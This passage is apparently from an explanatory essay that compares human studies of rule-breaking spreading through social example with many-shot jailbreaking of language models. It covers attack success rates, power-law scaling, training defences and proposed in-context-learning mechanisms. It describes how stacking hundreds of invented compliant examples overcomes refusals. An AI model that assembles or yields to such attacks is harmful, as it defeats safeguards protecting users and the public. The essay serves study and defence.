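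This comparison can't show whether the first sign encouraged theft or the second prevented it. *Yes!*, a popular book that Cialdini wrote with Noah Goldstein and Steve Martin, gives a theft rate of 2.92% for paths without a sign. If that figure is right, most of the gap came from the first sign, which described theft as common, even though it also made clear that theft was bad. The signs differed in their pictures as well as their wording, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on a larger scale.

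In 2009, Francesca Gino, Shahar Ayal and Dan Ariely used a live example instead of a sign. Students at Carnegie Mellon University had five minutes to find pairs of numbers adding up to 10 in twenty grids, at 50 cents per solved grid. When an experimenter checked their work, they solved about 7 on average. When they could shred their answer sheets and pay themselves from an envelope, they claimed about 12. In some sessions, a confederate stood up after about a minute, announced that he had solved everything and left with all the money. Nobody could have worked that fast, so the others could tell he had cheated, and they saw that nothing happened to him.

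With this confederate in the room, students claimed to have solved about 15 grids. But when he wore a T-shirt from the University of Pittsburgh, a neighbouring university, they claimed only about 9, fewer than when nobody cheated openly. In another version, the confederate didn't cheat but asked aloud whether cheating was allowed, and was told that people could do as they liked. Claims fell then too, even though the answer strongly implied that cheating was safe. Gino and her co-authors took this to mean that the question had made people think about honesty.

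This experiment calls for caution. In 2021 a journal retracted another paper on honesty, which Gino and Ariely had written with others, because it contained fabricated data. In 2025 Harvard revoked Gino's tenure after finding research misconduct in several of her studies. Both researchers deny fabricating data, and Harvard's findings did not concern the 2009 experiment. Independent research supports the basic claim that dishonesty spreads. The economists Robert Innes and Arnab Mitra found in 2013 that people in Arizona, California and India became more willing to deceive a stranger for money after learning that most others had done so. There is less evidence for the effect of the rival T-shirt.

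### From one broken rule to another

In 2008, Kees Keizer, Siegwart Lindenberg and Linda Steg asked whether seeing one rule broken leads people to break a different one. They ran six field experiments in Groningen, in the Netherlands. In one, they hung a flyer on the handlebar of each bicycle parked in an alley and counted how many owners threw it on the ground. The alley had a sign forbidding graffiti, and the wall beside the sign was clean on some days and covered with graffiti on others.

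| Violation that people could see or hear | What they might do | Without the violation | With the violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graffiti beside a sign forbidding it | Litter a flyer | 33% | 69% |
| Bicycles chained to a fence despite a ban | Take a forbidden short cut | 27% | 82% |
| Shopping trolleys left in a car park despite a request to return them | Litter a flyer | 30% | 58% |
| The sound of illegal fireworks | Litter a flyer | 52% | 80% |
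| Graffiti on a postbox | Take an envelope containing €5 | 13% | 27% |
| Litter around the postbox | Take the envelope | 13% | 25% |

These differences are large, and simple copying can't explain them, because nobody who took the envelope had seen anyone else take one. Keizer and his colleagues suggested that when people see evidence that others have disrespected one rule, they become less concerned with acting appropriately in general, and convenience or gain has more influence on what they do.

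Later experiments mostly had similar results, within limits. In a 2012 experiment by João Ramos and Benno Torgler, academics and postgraduates littered in 59% of cases when a university common room was messy, compared with 18% when it was tidy. Marc Keuschnigg and Tobias Wolbring ran three field experiments in Germany in 2015 and also found that seeing one norm violated encouraged people to violate that norm and others. But when they varied how much a person could gain by breaking the rule, disorder had an effect only when the stakes were low. We can't safely infer from experiments with graffiti and flyers that people will break a rule they take very seriously.

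### Milgram's peers

Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s concerned a more serious rule. An experimenter ordered participants to give a man a stronger electric shock each time he made a mistake. The shocks were fake, but the participants believed they were real, and 26 out of 40 continued to the maximum of 450 volts. The basic experiment is about authority, because the participants were following orders. In a variation published in 1965, Milgram added two confederates who sat beside the participant and shared the work.

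When the confederates refused to continue, one at 150 volts and the other at 210, only 4 of 40 participants went to the end. When both confederates continued without complaint, 29 of 40 did, barely more than the 26 who did so without them. The confederates' refusals therefore had a much larger effect than their compliance. In a further variation, a confederate pressed the switch while the participant did a secondary task, and 37 of 40 stayed until the end.

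This result is only weak evidence against the idea that examples of compliance overcome a refusal. The experimenter was already pressing people to continue, and that pressure worked on most of them, so obedient peers could add only a little. A model trained to refuse starts from the opposite position, since it declines unless something changes.

A better parallel is an experiment Milgram published in 1964, in which nobody ordered the participant to increase the shock. After each of the learner's mistakes, the participant and two confederates each proposed a shock level, and the lowest proposal counted, so the participant could always keep the shocks mild. The confederates proposed one step more each time. Participants who chose the level alone stayed near the bottom of the 30-step scale, while those in the groups climbed nearly halfway up it on average. The confederates' repeated, slowly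 escalating example led participants to give stronger shocks than they would have given alone, though many still stayed well below the level the confederates were proposing.

Even the effect of seeing others refuse may depend on how many people refuse and when. In 2009, Jerry Burger repeated a shortened version of Milgram's obedience experiment, stopping just after 150 volts, when it was clear who was willing to go on. Without a peer, 70% of participants were willing, compared with 63% of those who watched one confederate refuse at 90 volts, a difference that was not statistically significant. Milgram had used two confederates, who refused one after the other and at higher voltages.

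### Does a violation change what people think right?

Seeing someone break a rule might lead others to break it simply by showing that nobody punishes the violation. A student who watches a cheater walk out with ten dollars learns that he could get away with it too. If this were the whole explanation, the human findings would have little to do with many-shot jailbreaking, because nothing in a conversation punishes a model for answering.

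Expected punishment probably plays some part. Keuschnigg and Wolbring attributed their results to people taking disorder as a sign that nobody is enforcing the rules. They also found some evidence that disorder had a stronger effect in neighbourhoods with close social ties, where neighbours normally watch what goes on, so litter is more surprising.

But people break rules after others do even when there is no punishment to fear. In 2015 Andreas Diekmann, Wojtek Przepiorka and Heiko Rauhut had participants roll a die in private and report the number, and paid them more for some numbers than for others. No one could find out who had lied. Participants lied more after they saw the distribution of other people's reports, which showed how common lying was. The result with the cheater in the Pittsburgh T-shirt, if it is sound, also suggests that people respond to more than the chance of punishment.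 Participants saw him go unpunished, just as they did the apparent fellow student, but cheating went down.

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues instead that people follow a social norm only if they expect that enough others follow it and that enough others think they should. Seeing violations directly weakens the first expectation. A person can then stop following the norm without changing their mind about what is right, much as someone may give up queuing when the queue dissolves.

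In 2009, Bicchieri and Erte Xiao tested whether people's choices depend more on what they expect others to do or on what they expect others to approve of. Participants divided a sum of money between themselves and a stranger. Beforehand, some learned how earlier participants had divided it, some learned how earlier participants thought one ought to divide it, and some learned both, with the two in conflict. When they conflicted, people's choices followed what they expected others to do, and expected approval made no significant further difference.

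Bicchieri, Eugen Dimant, Simon Gächter and Daniele Nosenzo studied how this develops over time. In their experiment, published in 2022, participants could repeatedly give money to a charity or take money from it, and could see what some of the others had done, but nobody could punish anyone. When participants knew nothing about the people they observed, they followed the bad examples and ignored the good ones, so giving quickly declined. When they knew they had something in common with the others, they followed both kinds of example and the decline stopped.

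If a model responded to its examples as these participants responded to strangers, examples of compliance would weaken its refusals, but examples of refusal would do little to restore them. The asymmetry in people also fits a self-serving motive, since the bad example gave them an excuse to keep money they wanted. But a model gains nothing comparable by answering a harmful question.

How common a behavior is can also affect how moral people think it is. In nine experiments published in 2018, Björn Lindström and colleagues had participants watch other people make selfish or generous choices in a game and then judge them. Participants judged both selfish and generous choices as more moral, and less deserving of punishment, when the researchers made those choices common than when they made them rare. The choices involved small sums in an unfamiliar game, where people may have had no firm view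 of what was right. The experiments didn't test whether seeing people steal makes anyone more accepting of theft.

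## Many-shot jailbreaking: what was measured

People in the rule-breaking experiments saw a few bad examples or read one sentence about many of them. A many-shot jailbreak prompt contains hundreds of bad examples, written as an invented conversation that ends with the user's real question.

In 2023, researchers studied versions of the attack with only a few examples. In a 2024 paper, Anthropic increased the number to hundreds and measured how the model's behaviour changed as examples were added. Much of what is known about the size of the effect still comes from that paper.

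### Three kinds of bad behaviour

Most of the experiments used Claude 2.0, Anthropic's own chat model from 2023. Some also covered OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 and a small model from Mistral. Google's models are missing because their output did not include the probabilities needed to calculate an NLL.

One test used requests that a chat assistant ought to refuse, in four categories: violent or hateful content, deception, discrimination, and illegal or regulated goods. In another, the model answered yes-or-no questions that probe for traits such as psychopathy and narcissism. A third used harmless questions, for instance about buying a guitar. The assistant in the examples had answered each one with an insult, and the researchers checked whether the model would do the same.

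The insult test is useful for the comparison with people because it separates conforming to the examples from complying with a request. Someone who asks about guitars has not requested an insult, so a model that insults him is conforming to the examples. Much the same is true of the personality questions, since either answer would do what the user asked. The dangerous requests can't be used to separate the two, because conforming and complying lead to the same answer.

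### How often the model gave in

For the dangerous requests, Anthropic had Claude 2.0 itself classify each answer as a refusal or as potentially harmful. This classifier was right on about 98% of 2,000 hand-labelled answers. The table gives the share of answers it classified as potentially harmful.

| Shots | Violent or hateful | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
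| 1 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

All these figures are multiples of 1/256, so 0.4% is presumably a single answer. The classifier made occasional mistakes, so the true rates in the top rows, where the numbers are small, may well be zero.

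According to Anthropic's summary, the attack doesn't work at all with 5 shots and works consistently with 256. The table supports the 5-shot claim for dangerous requests. "Consistently" is a bit strong, because at 205 shots the attack on Claude 2.0 still failed for 27% to 61% of the requests, depending on the category.

The other two tests gave higher rates. All five models gave the psychopathic answer close to 100% of the time once the prompt held more than about 128 examples. Insults took far fewer examples. Claude 2.0 insulted the user more than half the time after only about 8, so the rule of thumb about 5 shots is not safe to apply to every kind of behaviour. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) reports the same early change in a small Llama 3.1 model from Meta. The model replied appropriately to 98% of harmless questions with no examples in the prompt,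 58% after four insulting examples and 3% or 4% after 48.

One possible reason for the difference is that refusal training concentrates on dangerous requests. A question about guitars contains nothing to refuse, so this training does less to counter the influence of the examples.

Anthropic tested prompts of up to 70,000 tokens for dangerous requests and reports no plateau in the rate of harmful answers. This is true for three of the four categories. In the fourth, discrimination, the rate rose by only 3 percentage points between 128 and 205 shots. With 256 questions, chance alone could produce a rise of about that size, so we can't tell whether the rate had begun to level off.

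A separate group within Anthropic's team repeated the experiment with its own code on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests for comparing jailbreaks. With 128 shots, Claude 2.0 produced the harmful behaviour for 31% of the 200 requests. HarmBench's creators had tried earlier methods on the same model without access to its weights, and the most successful of these worked for 2%. A coding error or an unusual set of questions is therefore unlikely to explain the original result, although the replication was not independent of Anthropic.

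### The power law

Harmful answers to the dangerous requests hardly ever appeared below 16 shots, so any effect of the first few examples would show only in the NLL. Anthropic calculated it for prewritten harmful answers, averaged it over many final questions and found that it followed a power law on every task it tested:

NLL = *C* · *n*^(−α) + *K*

The number of shots is *n*. *C* sets how high the curve starts, because the NLL with a single shot is *C* + *K*. The exponent α sets how quickly the NLL falls as *n* grows; if α were 0, further examples would make no difference. *K* is a floor that the NLL approaches but never reaches.

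If *K* is 0, the law is a straight line on log-log axes. The line passes through log *C* at one shot, so researchers call *C* the intercept. If *K* is greater than 0, the curve levels off.

Suppose, for illustration, that *C* is 10, α is 0.5 and *K* is 0. Calculating *e*^(−NLL) turns the NLL back into a probability.

| Shots | NLL | Probability of the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.005% |
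| 4 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 16 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 64 | 1.25 | 29% |
| 256 | 0.625 | 54% |

Four examples make this imaginary model about 150 times as likely to give the harmful answer, but someone who tried it on a hundred questions would probably conclude that they do nothing. So the finding that 5 shots have no effect on Claude 2.0 means only that any effect was too small to show up in a count of answers.

Doubling *C* to 20 makes the model more reluctant at the outset. An NLL of 2.5 then takes 64 shots instead of 16, and an NLL of 0.625 takes 1,024 instead of 256. Each target needs four times as many shots because the required number grows by a factor of 2^(1/α), which is 4 when α is 0.5. Halving α to 0.25 has a much larger effect. With *C* back at 10, an NLL of 0.625 would take 65,536 shots. Raising *K* can stop the attack at any length. With *K* at 2.3, the probability would never exceed about 10%.

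The formula can't be right for a prompt with no examples, since the NLL would be infinite at *n* = 0 and an untouched model does have some small chance of giving a harmful answer. Anthropic therefore also tried a modified law with one more constant, *n*ₒ:

NLL = *C* · (1 + *n*/*n*ₒ)^(−α) + *K*

This formula has a finite value at zero shots. It changes little while *n* is far below *n*ₒ and behaves like the ordinary power law when *n* is far above it. It fit the answers to the psychopathy questions well even with few shots, though Anthropic points out that this may be only because it has an extra constant.

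### What the NLL leaves out

A probability calculated from the average NLL can be far from the average success rate, because a few questions on which the model almost never gives the harmful answer can dominate the average NLL. Suppose a model gives the harmful answer to one question with a probability of 90% and to another with a probability of 0.01%. The average success rate is about 45%. The two NLLs are about 0.1 and 9.2, so their average is about 4.7, which converts to a probability of less than 1%.

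Long answers add another difficulty, because the NLL is computed for one exact wording. Claude 2.0's NLLs for the dangerous requests were in the hundreds, so it had practically no chance of writing any particular answer word for word, yet it complied with many of the requests in its own words. The trend in the NLL matters here, but its absolute value is almost no help in predicting how often the model will comply.

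The evidence for a power law is also stronger for some tasks than for others. On the yes-or-no personality questions, the NLL falls by several powers of ten, and a straight line over that range is hard to explain without a power law. On the dangerous requests, the NLL stays roughly between 400 and 600. Many smooth curves look nearly straight over such a narrow range, so these data fit a power law but do little to rule out alternatives.

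### Harmless tasks and larger models

Anthropic also tested harmless examples, using six sets of ordinary questions that included trivia, logic problems and common-sense reasoning. It ran the test on the base model for Claude 2.0, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant. The NLL of the expected answer again fell as a power law as the number of examples grew, which suggests that harmful content isn't essential to the effect.

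Anthropic calls this "some evidence" that the mechanisms are related, which seems about right. Power laws turn up in many unrelated processes, so two effects can share the form without sharing a cause, and the harmless tasks ran on a model without refusal training. Still, the subject of the examples seems to matter surprisingly little. The exponents for the four categories of dangerous request were also close to one another, although the requests had little in common. An explanation that relied on something peculiar to breaking rules would have to account for the same pattern in a trivia quiz, where no rule stands in the way of answering. (Why models learn from examples at all is a separate question.)

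Larger models were more susceptible. Anthropic fitted a power law to the results for each of several Claude 2.0 models of different sizes, all trained with reinforcement learning. The larger models tended to have larger exponents, so they needed fewer examples to reach a given probability of a harmful answer. Anthropic suggests this is because larger models are usually better at in-context learning, at least on some tasks.

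In an older family of models with up to 52 billion weights, Anthropic found that the same exponent fitted models of every size on two harmless tasks, a test of common misconceptions and a set of school maths problems. Size changed the floor *K* but not the speed of learning. This pattern did not hold for the psychopathy questions. So larger models learned faster from examples on some tasks, including harmful ones, but this is not a general law of in-context learning.

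Models from different companies or years differ in their refusal training as well as in size, so a comparison within one model family is weak evidence about them.

### Examples on a different topic

In the tests so far, the examples and the final request were on the same topic. Anthropic also tested final requests from the deception category with examples from other categories. The attack failed when all the examples came from the discrimination category. When they came from every category except deception, it worked as well as it did with examples of deception.

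In the other tests, the attack was usually weaker when Anthropic left the final request's category out of the examples, but it still grew stronger as the number of examples increased.

In the varied condition, the model had no earlier answers it could simply repeat, so the result looks more like generalisation. An assistant that answers harmful questions about one subject may have a loose rule about that subject, but one that answers them about everything else probably answers them about deception too. That inference is reasonable whether the model is learning a task from examples or taking others' conduct as evidence of what is appropriate, so the result does not favour social proof over ordinary in-context learning.

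In the Groningen experiments, seeing one kind of violation, such as graffiti, was enough to encourage a different kind, whereas many-shot jailbreaking of Claude 2.0 required varied examples. This contrast is suggestive at best, because narrow examples failed mainly on one pair of topics, and the people in Groningen were breaking minor rules that many of them broke anyway.

### What training changed

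Developers can defend a model by raising *C*, so that the model starts further from a harmful answer, or by bringing α close to zero, so that more examples stop having an effect. Raising *K* would also work. Anthropic tracked these constants while training its models.

"Many-shot Jailbreaking" first examines the ordinary training that turns a model into an assistant, both supervised training (on replies that someone has supplied) and reinforcement learning (on scores for the model's own replies). Both raised the intercept, so a harmful answer became less likely when the prompt held no examples. Neither reduced the exponent, and *K* didn't change much either, so the model remained just as responsive to examples as before.

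Reinforcement learning can also make a model's probabilities more lopsided in general, which might raise the NLL of a harmful answer even if the training did nothing specific to discourage such answers. To check this, Anthropic recalculated the NLLs after spreading out or sharpening the probabilities by various amounts. The general lopsidedness could account for only a small part of the rise.

Next, Anthropic trained a model on examples of the attack. The training prompts contained up to ten examples, many of them harmful, and always ended with a harmless reply for the model to learn. In tests with up to 30 examples, the intercept rose again and the exponent barely changed. Reinforcement learning on similar prompts, with a smaller version of Claude 2.0, had the same result.

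The training could still help. The number of shots required grows as a power of *C*, so a large enough rise in the intercept could push that number beyond what fits in the context window. But context windows keep growing, and anything that lowers the intercept again would undo the protection. Anthropic therefore doubted that such training was a long-term solution.

After the targeted training, harmful examples still made harmful answers more likely, but examples of good behaviour no longer made good answers more likely. In the charity experiment by Bicchieri and her colleagues, people who knew nothing about the others similarly followed bad examples and ignored good ones. For the model, the explanation is probably just that it had learned to give good answers whatever the examples were, so good examples had no further effect.

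Ackerman and Panickssery obtained a different result a year later. Panickssery had also worked on Anthropic's paper. They reproduced the power law in Llama 3.1, then trained the model on about 4,000 prompts, a mixture of attacks that ended in a proper reply, normal conversations and a few number puzzles. After this training, adding more examples no longer made the bad answer more likely on three of their four sets of questions. With 48 insulting examples in the prompt, the share of appropriate replies rose from 3% or 4% to at least 97%.

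On the remaining set, the harmful questions, the NLL still fell slowly as the number of examples grew. The model refused properly at 48 shots, but Ackerman and Panickssery projected that it would start to comply at around 256, in a prompt about four times as long as its context window. Training seems to have delayed the effect here, as it did in Anthropic's tests.

Ackerman and Panickssery attribute their success to varying the speaker labels in the training prompts, but the number of examples in those prompts may matter as much. Their training prompts contained up to 49 examples of harmful answers or 65 of insults, and their tests stopped at 48. Anthropic trained with at most 10 examples and tested with up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery thus showed that a small model can learn to resist attacks of the length it has trained on, including attacks with questions from new sources. In Anthropic's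 experiment, the resistance did not reliably extend to prompts much longer than those used in training.

Their work also bears on whether the harmful and harmless effects share a mechanism. Anthropic had warned that if the same circuits were responsible for both, it might be hard to stop the attack without damaging in-context learning in general. After Ackerman and Panickssery's training, Llama 3.1 was as good as before at a harmless task that it could learn only from examples, which was to label the digits in strings of ones and zeros as odd or even. So a model can stop following harmful examples and still learn from harmless ones. This doesn't refute a shared mechanism, since the training may have taught the model when to use what it learns from examples without changing its ability to learn from them. One simple task is also weak evidence that in-context learning survived in general.

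### Models since 2024

Newer large models seem less vulnerable to many-shot jailbreaking. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the attack on several models with no added defence. With 256 shots, it succeeded on 10.7% of HarmBench requests to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% of those to the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. In Anthropic's replication on the same benchmark, it succeeded on 31% of requests to Claude 2.0 with only 128 shots. The two teams used different classifiers and examples, though, so the gap is only a rough indication of progress.

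The rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 still rose as the prompts grew longer. Two much smaller models were more vulnerable. The attack's success rate rose from 22.0% at 32 shots to 39.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, and peaked at 63.5% at 64 shots for Llama 3.1. Chen and colleagues also report rates of about 10% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they label as 32-shot results. But they give the same label to the two small models' highest rates, which contradicts their own account of how those rates changed with prompt length. It is therefore unclear how many examples the prompts for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro contained.

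All these models date from 2025 or earlier. A limited search found no many-shot results for a model released in 2026, though some may exist. The obvious place to look is a system card, in which a developer describes its tests of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 covers a wide variety of pre-release tests. In the card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, Anthropic reports that the model gave harmless replies to a high proportion of single harmful requests and behaved much like Opus 4.8 in conversations of several turns. Neither result shows how the model would respond to hundreds of invented examples. A model may refuse almost every single request because its intercept is high, and its refusal rate on those requests doesn't reveal its exponent.

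The success rates that Chen and colleagues report have the same limitation. The researchers had no access to the commercial models' token probabilities, and without them it is hard to tell whether developers have made the models less responsive to examples or have only raised the number of examples needed to jailbreak them.

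## How examples in a prompt change a model's output

Anthropic's results on harmless tasks suggest that many-shot jailbreaking is ordinary in-context learning applied to harmful examples. This doesn't identify the mechanism, because researchers don't agree on how in-context learning works. The leading explanations are induction heads and task vectors, which researchers have found inside models; implicit optimisation, a mathematical equivalence between prompting and training; and Bayesian inference, which describes how the output changes as evidence accumulates in the prompt. These explanations overlap, and more than one could be right.

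All of them concern the transformer, the design behind almost every current language model. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for each token in the text, and updates these vectors in a series of layers. In each layer, attention heads add information from earlier tokens to the vectors of later ones. A small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each vector separately. After the last layer, the model calculates the probabilities for the next token from the last token's vector. Only attention moves information between tokens, so the examples in a prompt can affect the answer only through attention.

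### Induction heads

An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A has just appeared again, the head makes B more likely. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how this works. In an early layer, a "previous-token head" adds to each token's vector a record of the token before it, so B's vector shows that B came after A. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token with these records, finds the match at B and raises B's probability. A single layer can't do this because B and the second A have no information in common at the start (*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, 2025).

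The circuit works for any pair of tokens, even random ones that never occurred together in training. But a jailbreak prompt usually ends with a new question, so there is nothing to copy word for word. Olsson and colleagues suggest that induction heads also perform a "fuzzy" version of the operation, in which A and B need only resemble what came before. In many-shot jailbreaking, the final request would resemble earlier requests that were followed by answers, so the heads would raise the probability that the model starts to answer rather than refuse. Anthropic's tests with mismatched topics are compatible with this. Examples of discrimination alone failed on requests about deception, while examples from various other categories worked, perhaps because some of them were similar enough to the request.

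Olsson and colleagues tracked 34 transformers during training. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Most of this ability appeared abruptly, early in training, just as induction heads were forming. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the jump shifted to match. Disabling the heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning.

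The evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning in large models is mainly correlational, as the researchers who presented it acknowledge. Their measure of in-context learning is also very broad, since later tokens can be easier to predict for many reasons besides a set of worked examples. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) disabled different kinds of heads and concluded that "function vector" heads, which carry a compressed description of the task, matter more than induction heads when a model learns from a few examples. The two sets of heads overlapped little, although function vector heads also scored fairly high on tests for induction.

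Disabling any part of a model may do some damage, so such experiments need a control. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) compares the loss after disabling the 2% of heads in each layer that copy most strongly with the loss after disabling the same number of heads chosen at random.

### Task vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested whether a model compresses its examples into a single activation vector. One of their prompts was "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which the model should continue with "Yellow". They replaced "Corn" with an unrelated word, "Plum", and copied the vector for the last arrow from a middle layer. They then ran the model on "Corn →" without examples, replacing the arrow's own vector with the copied one. If the model still answers "Yellow", it must have got the task from the vector.

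The team tested this on seven openly available models with 18 simple tasks, such as translating a word or naming a country's capital. With the transplanted vector, the models kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy they had with examples. Without the vector or examples, accuracy was only 10% to 20%.

Hendel and colleagues also inserted vectors that conflicted with the examples in the prompt. In one test, the examples changed verbs from the present to the past tense, but the vector came from examples of the "-ing" form. The model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. In two other pairs of tasks, it followed the vector 77% and 78% of the time. So the vector can largely override examples that are still in the prompt.

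*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) uses this procedure to define when a task vector has formed. The model must perform nearly as well with the vector inserted as with the examples, and better than with no examples.

For many-shot jailbreaking, the vector might represent something like "answer every question". But Hendel and colleagues tested tasks with one-token answers, whereas a harmful answer can be hundreds of tokens long. They also left open how the model builds and uses the vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the vector is a weighted sum of the examples, but calls the mechanism "poorly understood".

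*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence closer to jailbreaking. The researchers tested several chat models on the kind of yes-or-no personality questions that Anthropic had used. When they added a vector associated with a trait such as psychopathy to a model's activations (activation steering), the model needed fewer examples before it gave psychopathic answers, and it needed more when they subtracted the vector. Shifting the activations in one direction can therefore replace some of the examples, though this doesn't prove that the examples act through the same direction.

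### How averaging could produce a power law

Anthropic used research on task vectors to build a simplified mathematical model of a many-shot prompt. In this model, early layers gather the content of each example at its last token. One attention head then spreads its attention evenly over these tokens, and the remaining layers compute the answer from the average and the final question. Continuing a repeated sequence with an induction head is a special case of this model.

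If *v*ᵢ is what the head takes from example *i*, its output after *n* examples is

*h*ₙ = (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ) / *n*

This average differs from its long-run value by a random amount that typically shrinks as 1/√*n*. Positive and negative deviations cancel on average, so the expected effect on the answer depends mostly on the square of the deviation, which shrinks as 1/*n*. For large *n*,

expected success rate ≈ limit + *c*/*n*

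where the constant *c* depends on how much the examples vary and how the later layers respond to the variation. The gap between the success rate and its limit is thus a power law with an exponent of −1. If the limit is above zero, the NLL approaches its own floor in the same way.

Anthropic found a second way to get the same exponent. Each prompt begins with a token that marks the start of the text, and the head gives this token some attention too. If the token gets as much attention as one example, its share with *n* examples is 1/(*n* + 1). That share, and with it the token's influence, falls from 50% with one example to about 6% with 16 and 0.4% with 256.

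Neither route depends on what the examples are about, so this simplified model would explain why trivia questions and dangerous requests both follow power laws. Anthropic left it to future work to test whether real models behave this way, and there are reasons for doubt. The simplified model gives the same exponent for a model of any size, while Anthropic measured larger exponents in larger models. Also, in the averaging version, 256 examples contribute the same content on average as one does, only more reliably. It isn't obvious that greater reliability alone could take Claude 2.0 from almost no harmful answers to a majority.

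### Implicit optimisation

Developers can change a model's behaviour by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a set of examples. Examples in a prompt may work like a very short round of fine-tuning whose effect disappears when the conversation ends. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025), a Google Research paper, proved an exact mathematical equivalence of this kind.

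Consider one token near the end of the prompt. Without the examples, attention passes a vector *a* to the MLP. With the examples it passes *a* + *d*, where *d* is the difference they make. The MLP begins by multiplying its input by a matrix of weights, *W*. One can get the same product by leaving the examples out and changing the weights instead:

*W*(*a* + *d*) = (*W* + Δ*W*)*a*, where Δ*W* = (*Wd*)*a*ᵀ / ‖*a*‖²

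This works because *a*ᵀ*a* equals ‖*a*‖², the squared length of *a*, so Δ*W* times *a* is *Wd*. Of all the weight changes that give this result, Δ*W* is the smallest. Δ*W* changes with each token added to the prompt, and Dherin and colleagues show that these changes have the form of gradient descent, which adjusts a model's weights in small steps during training.

The model never computes Δ*W*, and its actual weights stay the same. The equivalence holds for any prompt, with or without examples, and even for an untrained model with random weights. Dherin and colleagues point out that one can write any series of weight changes as gradient descent on some objective. The equivalence therefore explains learning only if the implied changes resemble those that real training on the same examples would make.

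The team tested this with a transformer trained on linear regression, predicting the output for a new input from example input-output pairs. Putting the pairs in the prompt reduced the error in much the same way as fine-tuning the MLP on them, and the implied weight changes pointed in a similar direction to those from fine-tuning. In a simplified transformer with specially chosen weights, the prompt has exactly the same effect as one step of gradient descent on the squared error.

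These experiments are weak evidence about chat models, because predicting numbers from a linear relationship is much simpler than answering a dangerous question. Δ*W* also depends on the token the model is processing, so in general no single retrained model would behave exactly like the original with the examples in its prompt. Dherin and colleagues did approximate one in a small transformer.

Chen and colleagues apply the idea to many-shot jailbreaking, which they describe as "implicit malicious fine-tuning". They first write the effect of the examples as a small training step on the harmful answers, then calculate how that step would shift the activations. This is useful for working out what the hypothesis implies, but it doesn't establish that the examples act as a training step.

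### Bayesian inference

Someone who opens a book in the middle can soon tell whether it is a cookbook or a crime novel, and will expect different sentences in each. In 2021, Xie and colleagues proposed that in-context learning is an inference of this sort. A model's pretraining text comes from many kinds of source, and the best prediction depends on which kind the current text belongs to. If *c* stands for a hypothesis about the text, such as what kind of document it is or who is speaking, the probability of the next piece of text is a weighted sum over the hypotheses:

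*p*(next text | prompt) = Σ *p*(next text | *c*) · *p*(*c* | prompt)

On this view, examples mainly change the weights *p*(*c* | prompt). The model could already produce the behaviour, and the examples make it more probable that the behaviour belongs in this text. This view fits many-shot jailbreaking, because a model usually learns how to produce harmful text in pretraining, and refusal training later makes the model unlikely to produce it.

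Suppose there are only two hypotheses, that the assistant in the text complies with harmful requests and that it refuses them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then has a simple form:

odds after *n* shots = prior odds × *L*ⁿ

The odds are the probability that the assistant complies divided by the probability that it refuses. The likelihood ratio, *L*, is how many times more probable a shot is if the assistant complies than if it refuses. In an invented example, the prior odds are one in a million and *L* is 1.5.

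| Shots | Odds of "this assistant complies" | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 0.00006 | 0.006% |
| 20 | 0.003 | 0.3% |
| 30 | 0.19 | 16% |
| 34 | 0.97 | 49% |
| 35 | 1.46 | 59% |
| 40 | 11 | 92% |
| 50 | 638 | 99.8% |

The odds pass one to one at the 35th shot. Each shot provides the same weak evidence, but the probability barely changes over the first 20 shots, rises by ten percentage points between the 34th and the 35th, and then levels off near 100%. This S-shaped curve appears whenever each shot independently multiplies the odds by the same factor. The logarithm of the odds then rises in a straight line, and converting it to a probability flattens the line at both ends, because a probability can't go below 0 or above 1.

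### From an S-curve to a power law

Many different NLL curves can produce an S-curve in probability, but the one produced by independent shots is not a power law. In the example, each shot at first lowers the NLL of compliance by about 0.4. Once compliance is clearly the more probable hypothesis, each further shot cuts the NLL by about a third. Under a power law with no floor, each cut of a third would take more shots than the one before, because the number of shots has to be multiplied by the same factor each time.

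Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, kept the shots independent but dropped the assumption that a hypothesis fully determines the answer. For two hypotheses, their formula is

*p* = (ρ₊*P*₊^(*kn*+1) + ρ₋*P*₋^(*kn*+1)) / (ρ₊*P*₊^(*kn*) + ρ₋*P*₋^(*kn*))

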